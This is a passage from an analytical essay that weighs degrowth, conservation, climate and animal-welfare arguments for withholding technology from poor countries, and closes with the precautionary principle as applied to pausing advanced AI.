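This result assumes that efficient new buildings replace all the world's existing ones, everyone uses the best available technology, and nobody consumes much more than enough. These assumptions are extremely ambitious. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also tried looser ones, which they still consider ambitious. They do not address whether people could afford the technology, and they expect that poorer countries would need major transfers of it from the North. The table's two middle totals are calculated from the per-person figures.

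| Assumptions for 2050 | Gigajoules per person a year | World total in exajoules |
|---|---|---|
| Modest consumption and the most efficient technology | 15.3 | 149 |
| Higher consumption, with smaller households, more meat and more driving | 24 | about 230 |
| Less advanced technology | 26 | about 250 |
| Higher consumption and less advanced technology | 40 | just under 400 |

Even in the last row, almost ten billion people could live decently on slightly less energy than the 418 exajoules that about 7.7 billion people used in 2019. So if efficient technology reaches poor countries quickly, no one has to stay poor for lack of energy.

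### How much production good lives need

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, apply the same approach to materials. They estimate that a decent living standard for 8.5 billion people in 2050 would take 30% to 44% of the energy and 29% to 42% of the materials that people use now. The lowest figure for materials assumes that people eat vegetarian diets and that about half of car travel shifts to public transport. Allowing for as much inequality as the public considers fair would add 40% to the minimum. By comparison, they estimate that raising every poorer country to Denmark's average income would require at least four times the world's present output.

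These percentages are for the whole world. Hickel and Sullivan estimate that more than 80% of people lack at least one part of the standard, and they call for "industrial advancement and increasing total production in lower-income countries".

Degrowth advocates also argue that we can learn little about poverty from output unless we know what people can buy. They define extreme poverty as being unable to afford a basic basket of food, clothing, heating and housing at local prices. By this measure, extreme poverty in China averaged 5.6% from 1981 to 1990, when the state still kept many prices low, and rose to a peak of 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s. By the World Bank's measure, it fell from 88% in 1981 to zero in 2018.

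Low official prices may make the 1980s look better than they were if food was rationed. China's child mortality also fell by about a third during the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with such an enormous rise in destitution. But Hickel and Sullivan are right that higher incomes do not help people if the price of food rises faster.

In a later paper, *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (2025), Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag calculated how much energy per person each country would need for its poorest tenth to reach a decent standard of living if its inequality did not change. The world average was 43 gigajoules per person, compared with the 55 that people use now. So most of the apparent surplus disappears if countries stay as unequal as they are.

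About half of the countries that Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag studied use too little energy to meet this standard. India, for example, uses 17 gigajoules per person and needs about 38. In roughly a third of the countries that fall short, energy use has declined since 1990. At current rates, India would reach the required level only after 2050, and Bangladesh only after 2080. The researchers call growth in the lowest-consuming countries "essential". Anyone who accepts their figures should regard a pause on electrification in a poor region as a serious loss.

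### Milanovic's arithmetic

The economist Branko Milanovic argues that degrowth cannot limit the world economy and end poverty without impoverishing most people in rich countries. In *The Illusion of “Degrowth” in a Poor and Unequal World*, an essay from 2017 that he republished in 2025, he supposes that world output stays at its current level. If the distribution of income also stays the same, about 15% of people remain below $1.90 a day. If everyone instead receives the median Western income, about $14,600 a year after tax, world output would have to be 2.7 times as large.

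The remaining option is for everybody to live on the world average of about $5,500. People above that level, just over a quarter of humanity, would lose almost two-thirds of their income on average, and the richest tenth would lose 80%. In *Degrowth* (2021), Milanovic adds that 86% of people in rich countries are above the world average, and that promising to cut their incomes would be political suicide for a party.

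Hickel replied in Resilience's *Degrowth* (2020) that degrowth aims to limit energy and material use, not GDP. Governments would shrink industries such as advertising, private jets and large cars while expanding public services, trains and renewable energy. People would need less income if healthcare and housing were cheap. He also points out that world GDP is about $17,600 a person. This is consistent with Milanovic's $5,500, which counts only household income, whereas GDP also includes public services and investment.

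This answers Milanovic's picture of a West where schools open for a third of their normal hours, but it is a weaker answer to his political objection. Hickel accepts that GDP may fall, and someone who loses a job in a car factory will notice the lost wages even if bus service improves. Milanovic also asks how a government would hold people to a modest basket of goods without wartime rationing. Hickel and Sullivan suggest making products last longer and reducing the purchasing power of the rich, but they do not show that voters would agree.

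Hickel goes too far when he says that GDP has no causal relationship with social outcomes. That may be nearly true among rich countries, but Pritchett and Summers found good, if imperfect, evidence that higher incomes reduce infant deaths in poor ones.

Rich countries could also grow very slowly instead of shrinking. In the main scenario of the Global Justice Project's *Prosperity Within Limits?* (2026), every country reaches a GDP of €60,000 a person by 2100. The richest regions grow by 0 to 0.5% a year and the poorest by 3 to 4%. At 3.5% a year, a poor country's income would rise nearly thirteenfold by then. Reason's *The War on Economic Growth Is a War on the Poor* (2026) attacks a related report for proposing to cap growth in rich countries, and argues that no poor country has achieved decent living standards without first getting richer. But poor countries do get much richer in this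 scenario. A stronger objection is that poor countries may not be able to grow that fast for 74 years while their richest customers hardly grow.

Milanovic's arithmetic does show a real danger for the poor. If governments limited the world's output or energy use without redistributing it, they would keep the poor in poverty, an outcome Hickel rejects.

### What poor countries would lose if rich ones bought less

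Even if rich countries shrink only their own economies, they will buy less from poorer ones. In *A growing problem*, the journalist Ryan Avent accepts that making goods for export has been the most successful way to reduce poverty on a large scale, and that this approach would become harder if rich consumers stopped buying.

Fevereiro and Lowe used 2011 world trade tables to estimate the immediate effect of rich countries reducing their material use by 10%, a cut they consider roughly right for an initial five-year period. If rich countries achieved this by buying less, GDP and employment in the South would each fall by 1.1% on average. Brazil's GDP would fall by only 0.3%, because it depends less on trade, while Middle Eastern oil exporters' GDP would fall by 1.8%. The trade balance would worsen in every Southern country or region.

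However, "green growth" would cause similar damage. If rich countries used 10% less material by making production more efficient, the South's GDP would fall by 1.7% on average if Northern firms kept the savings, or 0.7% if they passed them on as lower prices. The objection therefore applies to almost any plan that reduces rich countries' demand for raw materials, so it is unfair to use it against degrowth alone. The estimates are rough because they leave out later changes in exchange rates and investment, which Fevereiro and Lowe expect to make the losses larger.

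Leoni, Jackson and Jackson (2026), in *Post-growth and the North-South divide*, modelled some of these later effects. In their simulations, the North gradually limits its use of resources while the South keeps growing. The South earns less foreign currency from exports and struggles to pay for imports. Its currency loses value, and prices, public debt and unemployment rise. In a country that imports its medicines, such a crisis could delay treatment as much as a ban would.

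Leoni and colleagues found that payments from the North would let the South continue to develop, but the world would use more resources and the North's economy would become less stable. Terzi (2024) doubts that rich countries would pay, since they tend to become less generous when they have less. The United States cut its support for HIV treatment in 2025 even while its economy was growing, so poor countries have good reason to want the money before the contraction begins.

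Hickel answers that poor countries should stop depending on Northern buyers altogether. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Strunk (2023), in *Degrowth and the Global South*, call this a twin problem, because the dependence is both a reason for degrowth and an obstacle to it. A country can become more self-reliant, but a factory that sews shirts for export cannot switch to making antibiotics within a year, and it would probably have to import the machines. Avent makes a better point in degrowth's favour. He doubts that rich people's consumption is a sensible way to help the poor, and suggests that anyone who defends growth for the sake of the poor should also want more investment in poor countries and more migration from them.

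Migrants send home more money than rich governments give in aid, and many would lose work if rich economies shrank. Degrowth authors often propose sharing the remaining work through shorter hours, which might save migrants' jobs but could still reduce the amount they send.

A contraction could also slow invention, which in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues eventually harms poor countries too. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the Financial Times*, quotes the newspaper's argument that the growth of solar power and batteries made fortunes in rich countries and now supplies electricity to millions in poor ones.

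Solar power also supports the degrowth case. Panels became cheap largely because governments subsidised them and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand, and degrowth authors want this kind of industry to grow. Hickel and Sullivan would devote some of the world's spare capacity to science and suspend patents where necessary. Malaria vaccines already depend heavily on public and charitable money, so a smaller market for luxuries might not delay them much. The risk of delay is greater for technologies that nobody set out to invent for the poor. Mobile phones spread through Africa after rich customers had paid for the early, expensive versions, and it is hard to see how a planner could have known in advance to protect them.

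### How good the research is

In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 publications and classified almost 90% as opinion rather than analysis. Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analysed quantitative data, and 23 analysed qualitative data, often from a handful of interviews. Few studies looked at public support for degrowth, and most of those concluded that it was politically infeasible.

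Parrique reports that Kallis called the review "a bad-faith hit piece", and objects to how Savin and van den Bergh chose their sample. They excluded books and included only publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. The title requirement leaves out *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, which contains some of the best evidence for the degrowth position. The search also ended in February 2023, before the recent models of trade between North and South appeared.

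Serious quantitative studies now examine how much energy people need and how an economic contraction in rich countries would affect poor ones. But the energy studies show only that a decent life for everyone is physically possible, and the trade studies suggest that a badly managed contraction would hurt poor countries. Neither group of studies shows that a government could carry out the whole degrowth programme.

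### Post-development thought

Hickel and Sullivan want everyone to have refrigerators, phones and modern healthcare. Post-development writers and some earlier critics of industry question whether imported technology is a benefit.

In 1909 Mohandas Gandhi attacked railways, doctors and machinery in his book *Hind Swaraj*. According to Hickel, Gandhi believed that Western industry depended on plundering the South, and wanted production to serve people's needs and the "art of living nobly". Gandhi later made an exception for the sewing machine.

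The social critic Ivan Illich argued in the 1970s that a useful tool becomes harmful once people can no longer manage without it. He calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, maintaining it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, hardly faster than walking, but new roads and distant shops had made walking impractical.

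The economist E. F. Schumacher wanted poor countries to use different machines from rich ones, not to go without. In *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), he imagined that equipping one worker costs £1 in a traditional village and £1,000 in a rich country. He thought poor countries need a £100 technology that local people can afford and repair. People now usually call this *appropriate technology*.

In the 1990s two Latin American writers questioned the idea of development itself. Gustavo Esteva traced it to a 1949 speech by President Truman, which in his view made two billion people "underdeveloped" overnight. Arturo Escobar argued that development experts describe very different societies only by what they lack, and so make their own advice seem necessary.

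Poor people's own choices are the main evidence against the strongest version of this view. Milanovic notes that people move from Morocco to France because they expect to be better off there. In the Kenyan trial, nearly every household accepted electricity when it was free. The decent-living studies also draw on people's choices, since they include an item only if it is the only way to meet a need or if people around the world overwhelmingly prefer it.

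Schumacher does better on this test than Gandhi or Illich. From the 1980s, farmers in Bangladesh bought more than a million treadle pumps, cheap foot-operated machines for irrigating small fields. But many switched to diesel pumps when these became affordable. They seem to have valued the simpler technology because they could afford it, not because they objected to engines.

Post-development writers can reply that power shapes what people want. In the 1970s companies promoted infant formula in poor countries, sometimes through saleswomen dressed as nurses. Many mothers who bought it had no clean water to mix it with, and their babies fell ill. Those purchases were weak evidence that formula benefited the mothers or their babies. Illich could say something similar about a commuter who wants a car in a city without buses.

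But deprivation shapes preferences too, as Sen argued about widows near Calcutta, so a family that has never had electricity may not know what it is missing. A better test is whether people still want a technology after they have used it, when they know its drawbacks and have a real alternative. Infant formula fails this test where the water is dirty. Some benefits also hardly depend on preferences. A malaria vaccine can save a child's life regardless of what advertising has led the parents to want.

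The argument about power also applies to whoever withholds a technology. A foreign campaigner who decides that villagers only think they want electricity is exercising power over them. Most post-development writers would accept this, because they want communities to decide for themselves. The Zapatistas, an indigenous movement in southern Mexico that Esteva advised, run their own clinics, which use both modern and herbal medicines. Post-development thought therefore gives a community a strong reason to resist pressure to adopt a technology, but gives outsiders no right to withhold it. It offers less guidance when members of the community disagree, or when adults refuse a medicine that their children need.

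### Which pauses degrowth supports

Supporters of degrowth favor forgoing and reversal in rich countries, mainly for goods that use a lot of energy or materials and do little for well-being, such as private jets and clothes that people wear only a few times. Some also judge technologies by other standards. At a workshop that Pansera and colleagues held at a degrowth conference in 2018, participants wanted digital technology that was freely accessible, fair, sustainable and democratically controlled, and they feared technology that would let an elite decide who gets scarce resources. The workshop had only twenty participants, who had chosen to attend, so it is weak evidence of what supporters in general think, and it doesn't show what poor people want.

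In poor countries, the ecological version of degrowth rules out most of the same steps when they keep people from meeting their needs. It rules out withholding efficient technology, since the low energy estimates depend on everyone having it, and using patents to block cheap copies. It doesn't justify a donor's decision to stop paying for HIV drugs. It also doesn't justify a sudden ban like Sri Lanka's on fertiliser, because degrowth is supposed to be planned. Post-development thinkers are more open to a poor community giving up a technology, provided the people who depend on it have made the decision.

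Economic contraction in rich countries can have the same effect as withdrawing technology from poor ones. If a poor country loses the export income that pays for its medicines, its patients suffer the same loss even if rich countries meant only to reduce their own consumption. Hickel's aims therefore require rich countries to arrange payments and new sources of trade before they cut their imports.

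Degrowth gives much less guidance about an invention that uses a lot of energy in rich countries now but might save lives in poor ones later. Its supporters could reasonably disagree about whether to pause the invention, and to decide, they would need to estimate how much harm the delay would do.

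## Weighing the objections from environmental ethics

Most supporters of degrowth want poor people to have more of the technologies they need, but three arguments in environmental ethics, the study of what people owe to nature, imply that poor people should sometimes go without. The first is that wild nature has a value of its own, which can outweigh what people would gain by using it. The second is that some technologies harm other people through the environment. The third is that development can harm animals, because people tend to eat more meat as they get richer, and most meat now comes from factory farms.

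### Rolston's case for putting nature first

In the 1950s a campaign against mosquitoes largely rid the lowlands of southern Nepal of malaria. The disease had kept most outsiders away, although the Tharu people had lived there for centuries. Settlers then moved in, cleared forest for crops and poached animals, including Bengal tigers and Asian rhinos. In 1973 the government turned an old royal hunting reserve into Chitwan National Park. Nobody may live there, and soldiers stop local people from grazing cattle or cutting timber. Nearby villages get 30% of the park's income, but most people in the region were still poor when the American philosopher Holmes Rolston visited in 1998.

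Rolston (1998), in *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics*, defends the park and says that he puts the tigers first. He had given his reasons in an earlier essay, *Feeding People versus Saving Nature* (1996):

1. People buy Christmas presents and concert tickets while others starve, and rich countries close their borders to the poor. If such choices are ever right, feeding people does not always come first.
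2. Much hunger comes from unfair distribution, since a fifth of the world's people consume four fifths of what it produces. We should tax the wealthy before we clear wild land.
3. Clearing the land would help only for a while. The soil under tropical forest is often poor, and a growing population would soon be hungry again.
4. The loss of a species is permanent, because extinction ends a whole line of descent as well as individual lives.
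5. The right to develop land is not absolute. Zoning laws limit it everywhere, and they can limit it to protect nature too.

Rolston concludes that when enough of these conditions hold, we should sometimes save nature even if people go hungry. He thinks people in very species-rich forests should keep to their traditional ways of life or move elsewhere, even if population growth makes them poorer. He also defends Zimbabwe's policy of shooting poachers, which had killed more than 150 people, because Africa's black rhinos had declined from 65,000 to 2,500 in twenty years.

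### Replies from Attfield and Brennan

Attfield (1998), in *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*, objects that Rolston's first step relies on what people already do. They may be wrong to spend so much on Christmas, and even if they are not, their spending shows only that people may sometimes withhold help. Someone who buys a concert ticket leaves a hungry farmer as he was, but a soldier who keeps the farmer off the land stops him from feeding himself, which needs a stronger justification.

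Rolston counts rich people's refusal to share among the conditions under which poor people may have to go hungry, so the poor suffer for an injustice that others commit. The philosopher Andrew Brennan, an angrier critic, accuses him of ignoring the history and politics behind poverty and of being ready to let "hungry people die at the fences". Rolston replies that he condemned the unfair distribution himself. He adds that anyone who lets people into the park until society becomes fairer has decided against the tigers by default, because they will be extinct long before then.

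The third step depends on evidence about population, and Attfield doubts much of it. He cites research on the Akamba of Kenya, whose land became greener and more productive while their numbers grew, although experts had predicted it would turn to desert. Rolston also warned that people had captured 40% of the plant growth on land, and that this could rise to 80% if population and economic demand doubled. Attfield answers that the 40% includes all the plants on land people have altered, and that people use closer to 5%.

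Rolston compares unregulated population growth to cancer and calls a tenth child a tragedy. Attfield rejects the comparison. He argues that if some of the child's siblings died, the child would no longer be one too many, but the value of the child's life would not have changed. He also fears that people who think of others as a cancer will stop trying to save them.

Attfield's answer to Rolston's question is "a heavily conditional 'yes'". He would let starving people settle wild land if they could live there sustainably and would not get help elsewhere. But he would protect the last habitats of a species, because saving its last members also makes all their descendants possible. He and Rolston mainly disagree about how often people's needs conflict with protecting nature. Attfield thinks that real development has to be sustainable and so will seldom destroy much nature. Rolston replies that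 farming can feed people sustainably and still wipe out tigers.

Nepal's history since then partly supports both of them. The country had about 120 tigers in 2009 and 355 in 2022, an increase that would hardly have been possible if settlers had cleared the park. But the number of births per woman has fallen from nearly five in the mid-1990s to about two, and the share of Nepalis in poverty has at least halved. Rolston was right that the dilemma was real, but Nepal did not have to stay poor to protect its tigers.

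### Hardin's lifeboat

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin went much further than Rolston. In 1974 he compared each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, while 100 more swim around it. If the people aboard let everyone in, the boat sinks and everyone drowns. Hardin concluded that rich countries should refuse food aid, because it lets poor populations grow until they face a bigger famine. The same reasoning would count against almost any technology that keeps poor people alive.

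Hardin's forecast has not come true. He used India as an example of a country that aid would only make more crowded. India's population has more than doubled since then, but its grain harvest has roughly tripled, and Indian women now have about two children each instead of more than five. Parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive and when women have more education and access to contraception. The Green Revolution is especially hard to reconcile with Hardin's argument, since Gollin and colleagues estimate that it slowed population growth.

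The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich made a similar mistake in their 1968 book, which warned of mass starvation in the near future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, they later said the book's most serious flaw was that it was too optimistic, because population growth and rising consumption were likely to cause catastrophic climate change. The threat of climate change may be a good reason to worry about emissions, but not to let poor people starve, since they emit very little.

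### Guha on who pays for wilderness

In 1989 the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha argued that American ideas about wilderness do harm when conservationists export them to crowded countries. His main example was Project Tiger, a network of reserves that the Indian government set up in the 1970s with strong support from international conservation groups. Officials moved villagers off the land. Those who stayed nearby lost access to firewood and grazing, and tigers sometimes killed their relatives. The reserves mostly benefited wealthy tourists. Guha called this a transfer of resources from the poor to the rich, and complained that dirty water, eroded soil and other environmental problems that directly hurt the poor got much less attention.

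Someone who raises this objection can believe that tigers are worth great sacrifice and still ask why a Tharu farmer should give up more for them than a donor in Colorado. Rolston could accept much of this, since he would rather tax the rich. But governments find it easier to keep farmers out of a forest than to tax foreigners, so the poor lose the use of the forest first and may never receive the help they were supposed to get in return.

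Some philosophers once defended a stronger position than Rolston's. J. Baird Callicott argued in 1980 that only the community of living things as a whole has value in itself, and that its members matter for what they contribute to it. Critics pointed out that humans are members too, so the view seemed to permit sacrificing them, and one called it "environmental fascism". Callicott later gave priority to duties that come from closer communities and stronger interests, and a child's interest in surviving malaria is among the strongest.

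### Which pauses the value of nature could justify

Rolston's argument works best for a limited area of land that contains something irreplaceable and would make poor farmland. It can justify keeping ploughs and chainsaws out of such a place, provided the people who lose by it can make a living elsewhere. It counts against delaying high-yielding crops, because they spare forest, and gives almost no support to delaying a vaccine, which requires no forest to be cleared. Rolston does observe that modern medicine helped forest peoples to multiply, but withholding medicine for that reason would repeat Hardin's mistake.

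Malaria control in Nepal is a harder case, because it led directly to the clearing of the forest. A twenty-year delay would probably have saved many tigers, but it would also have left people to die of a disease that the government knew how to control. Rolston suggests only that the people who eradicated the mosquitoes may have attacked poverty in the wrong way. The government could have protected more forest before the settlers arrived, which would have saved the tigers without delaying malaria control.

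The gene drives that researchers hope to use against malaria could in principle wipe out a species of mosquito. If every species has value as a line of descent, then malarial mosquitoes do too. But Rolston weighs values against each other, and the gain to people would be large and lasting, while thousands of other mosquito species would remain. A better environmental reason for caution is that nobody knows exactly how the loss would affect other animals, but this supports careful testing rather than ruling the technology out.

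### When a technology harms other people

Few people would say that a ban on leaded petrol wrongs the drivers it leaves worse off, because nobody has a claim to a benefit that depends on poisoning others.

Fossil fuels raise the same issue on a much larger scale. The philosopher Chad Vance quotes John Broome's view that people who cause emissions harm others and do them an injustice. If so, a government that stops a coal plant in a poor country may be preventing harm to people in Bangladesh, even as it deprives the plant's customers of electricity. But Vance points out that, on this view, if someone who goes for a joyride harms others by adding carbon dioxide to the air, so does someone who cooks dinner, and almost everyone thinks cooking is permissible.

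Countries that consider stopping other people's emissions have usually emitted a great deal themselves. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, discusses what someone owes to the likely victims of her own past actions. Suppose you put poison in a teapot this morning, and somebody will drink from it this afternoon unless you warn her. If you say nothing, you fail to stop your earlier action from killing her, which Unruh calls *letting oneself do harm*. She compares two versions of the case:

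- You can either warn the tea drinker or save two strangers from drowning. Most people think you should warn the tea drinker, because you put her in danger.
- Two people will drink the tea, and you can reach them only by running over a stranger who is trapped on the road. Most people think you must not do it.

Unruh concludes that letting oneself do harm is a kind of allowing harm, but harder to justify than the ordinary kind because we have special obligations to people we have wronged by putting them at risk. She applies this to governments, which last long enough to be responsible for what they did decades ago. A government that funded coal power and does nothing about climate change fifty years later lets itself do harm, even if it has stopped adding to the problem.

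On this account, rich countries have a stronger duty to limit climate change than they would if somebody else had caused it, but they may not fulfil that duty by any means they like. A rich country that spends its money on flood defences rather than on a power station in Malawi resembles the person who warns the tea drinker and leaves the strangers in the pond. Stopping Malawi from building a power station with its own money is closer to running over the stranger on the road. Most rich countries are also still contributing to climate change, so they could protect its victims by cutting their own emissions first.

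### Subsistence emissions and luxury emissions

In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue distinguishes *subsistence emissions*, which meet vital needs, from *luxury emissions*, which are trivial, and argues that the luxuries should be cut first. He therefore rejects the view, common among economists, that the world should reduce emissions wherever this is cheapest. That could mean taking fuel from a family that can pay little for it so that somebody richer can keep driving a sports car, which Shue thinks would be unjust.

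Whatever the amount of carbon dioxide, emissions count as subsistence emissions only if they meet a vital need that people have no reasonable way of meeting with lower emissions. Emissions from running a clinic's refrigerator on diesel qualify if the clinic has no other power, but not once it can afford solar panels and batteries. Many emissions, including much of what factories emit, are neither vital nor frivolous.

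In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue recalls that he wanted to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from losing access to energy when governments put a price on carbon. Clean energy can now be just as affordable, which weakens the case for new fossil fuels but not the case for protecting the poor. If solar power is cheap over its lifetime but expensive to install, a poor country still needs a loan to install it.

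Shue's distinction only partly answers Vance's puzzle, since subsistence emissions warm the planet as much as any others. Some philosophers compare the people who produce them to a hiker who breaks a window to get into a stranger's cabin and survive a blizzard. The hiker does nothing wrong but should pay for the window. On this view, people who meet their needs with fossil fuels may later owe compensation to those the emissions harm, unless paying it would push them back below a decent standard of living.

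### Limits on finance for gas power in Africa

Since 2017 many rich countries and development banks have restricted their funding for fossil fuel projects abroad. At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, more than thirty governments promised that by the end of 2022 they would stop new public finance for such projects unless the projects captured their carbon, with some exceptions. The policies have since diverged.

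| Lender | Restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Stopped financing oil and gas extraction after 2019, except for some gas projects in the poorest countries; could still finance gas power stations | In June 2025 it lifted its ban on nuclear power, but its board could not agree about gas extraction |
| European Investment Bank | Stopped financing most fossil-fuel energy projects after 2021 | No general reversal |
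| United Kingdom | Ended most support for fossil-fuel projects abroad in March 2021 | In December 2025 it withdrew $1.15 billion of earlier support for a gas export project in Mozambique |
| United States | From 2021 opposed most fossil-fuel lending by development banks, but could support gas power in the poorest countries | In 2025 it reversed this policy and urged the World Bank to finance gas |

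In early 2026, a poor country could still get public money for a gas power station, but from fewer lenders and often on stricter conditions.

A 400-megawatt gas plant running at 60% of its capacity produces roughly 2.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would give about 4.2 million people 500 kilowatt-hours each, more than twice the average use per person in sub-Saharan Africa excluding South Africa. Not counting methane leaks, the plant would emit about 840,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is 0.2 tonnes for each person supplied, which the average American causes in about five days.

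The total for the continent would also be small. Todd Moss, who runs the research group Energy for Growth Hub, calculated that if sub-Saharan countries other than South Africa tripled their electricity use with gas alone, they would add about 0.6% to the world's emissions.

Even a small share of global emissions can cause deaths. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 if the world did little about climate change. At that rate, each year of the plant's operation would cause about 190 deaths. The estimated number of deaths falls by about half if governments cut emissions steeply, and it is very uncertain in either case.

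Whether the plant would save more people than that depends on what would happen without it:

- *Diesel generators.* These emit about twice as much per unit of electricity as a gas plant. If half the plant's output replaced diesel, it would add nothing to emissions overall.
- *Solar power and batteries.* If these could supply the same electricity just as soon and at a similar price, refusing to finance the gas plant would cost its customers little and would save lives elsewhere.
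- *No new electricity.* Among 4.2 million people in a poor country, perhaps 7,000 infants die each year. On Pritchett and Summers's estimate that 1% more income reduces infant deaths by about 0.3%, the plant would have to raise incomes by about 9% to save 190 of them. That is a lot for one power station, though this leaves out lives saved in better-equipped hospitals, and infants lose more years of life than the mostly older people who die from heat.

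The amount of electricity Africans have lost to limits on gas finance is much harder to estimate. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, but the limits explain only a small part of this. Nigeria has about 13,000 megawatts of generating capacity, most of it gas-fired, and usually delivers less than half of that because of gas shortages, a weak grid and unpaid bills. Another power station would not fix these problems. Some of the biggest projects the limits affected, including the one in Mozambique, were also meant to export gas rather than power African homes.

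African politicians have nonetheless called the limits unjust. Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice-president, argued in 2021 that poor countries needed gas as a bridge to cleaner energy, and that rich countries were denying them finance for it while still relying on gas themselves. The complaint became stronger in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Germany's chancellor went to Senegal to discuss buying its gas. Mohamed Adow, a Kenyan climate campaigner, argues instead that new gas projects mostly serve foreign buyers and could leave Africans paying for plants that nobody needs in twenty years. Africa's imports of Chinese solar panels rose by about 60% in the year to June 2025, which suggests that many buyers already prefer an alternative. Africans are also among the people most likely to be harmed by climate change.

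The limits are most plausibly a harm when a rich country does more than keep its own money. A national lender that declines to finance a plant withholds help. Rich countries come closer to blocking a plant when they use their majority of votes at the World Bank to stop it from financing one that a poor member wants, since the bank exists to serve its poorer members. Britain did withdraw from a project in Mozambique, but the project was mainly for export, so the withdrawal took little electricity from anyone.

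Shue's distinction gives a reasonable test for the rest. If a gas plant would supply homes and clinics that cannot get clean power at a similar price, its emissions are mostly subsistence emissions, and a lender that refuses it while financing luxuries at home is asking the poor to make the first cuts. If the lender offers to finance solar power of equal value, it has mostly met the objection. Clare Heyward and Edward Page call the harms that climate policies themselves cause some communities "secondary injustices", and argue for compensation (summarised in Mosquera and Torpman 2024, *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*).

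### Rising incomes and factory farming

People usually eat more meat as they get richer. In China, consumption rose from about 4 kilograms per person a year in 1961 to more than 60 today. Much of the extra meat comes from chickens and pigs kept in crowded sheds, where many suffer for most of their lives. Some people who want to do as much good as possible therefore worry that saving or enriching poor people causes more suffering than it prevents. The philosopher Michael Plant examined this *meat eater problem* in 2022. If it is as serious as some people fear, delaying technological development in a way that keeps people poor might do more good than harm.

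Suppose a vaccine saves a child who lives another sixty years and eats 10 kilograms of factory-farmed chicken a year. That is about six birds a year, each living about six weeks, so over those sixty years the person causes around 40 years of chicken life. For the chickens' suffering to outweigh sixty good years of human life, a year in a chicken shed would have to be about one and a half times as bad as a human year is good. Few people would say it is. But the total harm to animals rises if the person also eats eggs and farmed fish, and it becomes enormous if we count farmed shrimps and believe they suffer much.

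Nobody knows how to compare these experiences with confidence, and other effects are just as uncertain. Farms replace wild habitats, so more farming may mean fewer wild animals, which is good or bad depending on what their lives are like. If fewer children die, parents may have fewer children, so saving lives may not add many more people who eat meat. Income alone does not determine what people eat. India is far richer than it was in 1961, but its people still eat only about 5 kilograms of meat each per year, partly for religious reasons.

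The worry may still be right despite this uncertainty. A small chance of causing suffering on a huge scale can matter a great deal, and someone with money to give away may reasonably spend it on animals instead of vaccines. That donor withholds help from poor people to help animals. Obstructing a vaccine so that fewer people will live to eat chicken is much worse, because the children who die have not yet harmed any animal and might never have done so.

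Keeping people poor to reduce animal suffering would also burden the wrong people. An average American eats more than ten times as much meat as an average Nigerian, so the same reasoning would be a stronger case for making Americans poor first. Hardly anyone proposes that, because governments can reduce the suffering directly. The European Union banned the smallest cages for laying hens in 2012, and Europeans still eat eggs. Campaigners can ask for similar rules in African countries, where many of the large farms have not been built yet and building them without cages would be cheaper than replacing the cages later.

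## Weighing a delay against the danger it averts: the case of advanced AI

Governments often delay a technology because it might be dangerous. With the first rotavirus vaccine, officials could compare the number of bowel blockages it might cause with the number of deaths from diarrhoea it might prevent. Nobody can make such a comparison for advanced AI, which might cure most diseases and might, as some researchers fear, kill everyone. Philosophers have suggested several ways to think about choices like this, and their strengths and weaknesses are easier to see if we apply them to vaccines and crops before AI.

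### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that we should act against a serious danger before science has proved that it exists. It has weak and strong versions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. The declaration governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry it out.

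The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle but argues that a strong one gives no guidance. Testing a drug for years protects patients from an unsafe drug, but some may die waiting for a good one. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Golden rice might damage an ecosystem, but keeping it from farmers might leave children blind. A principle that forbids every step with a possible risk to health would forbid both approving the rice and refusing it. Sunstein thinks people miss this partly because they mind losses more than missed gains and because they assume that nature is harmless.

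Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that it should apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply is fair in a rich country, where life without some new pesticide is usually quite safe, but less convincing where malaria already kills many children, because the existing danger there is also severe.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids paralysis by limiting the principle to certain cases. He starts from a rule called *maximin*, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, and thinks we should follow it only under four conditions:

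- We cannot estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- We care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The danger is realistic.

Advanced AI may well meet most of these conditions for maximin, but people differ in how much they care about the possible gains. A healthy thirty-year-old in Switzerland might be content with an ordinary life and see little need for superhuman medicine. A mother in Malawi whose child has an incurable disease cares a great deal about it, and the minimum she is guaranteed under a pause includes her child's death. The case for maximin is therefore weakest for people who are badly off.

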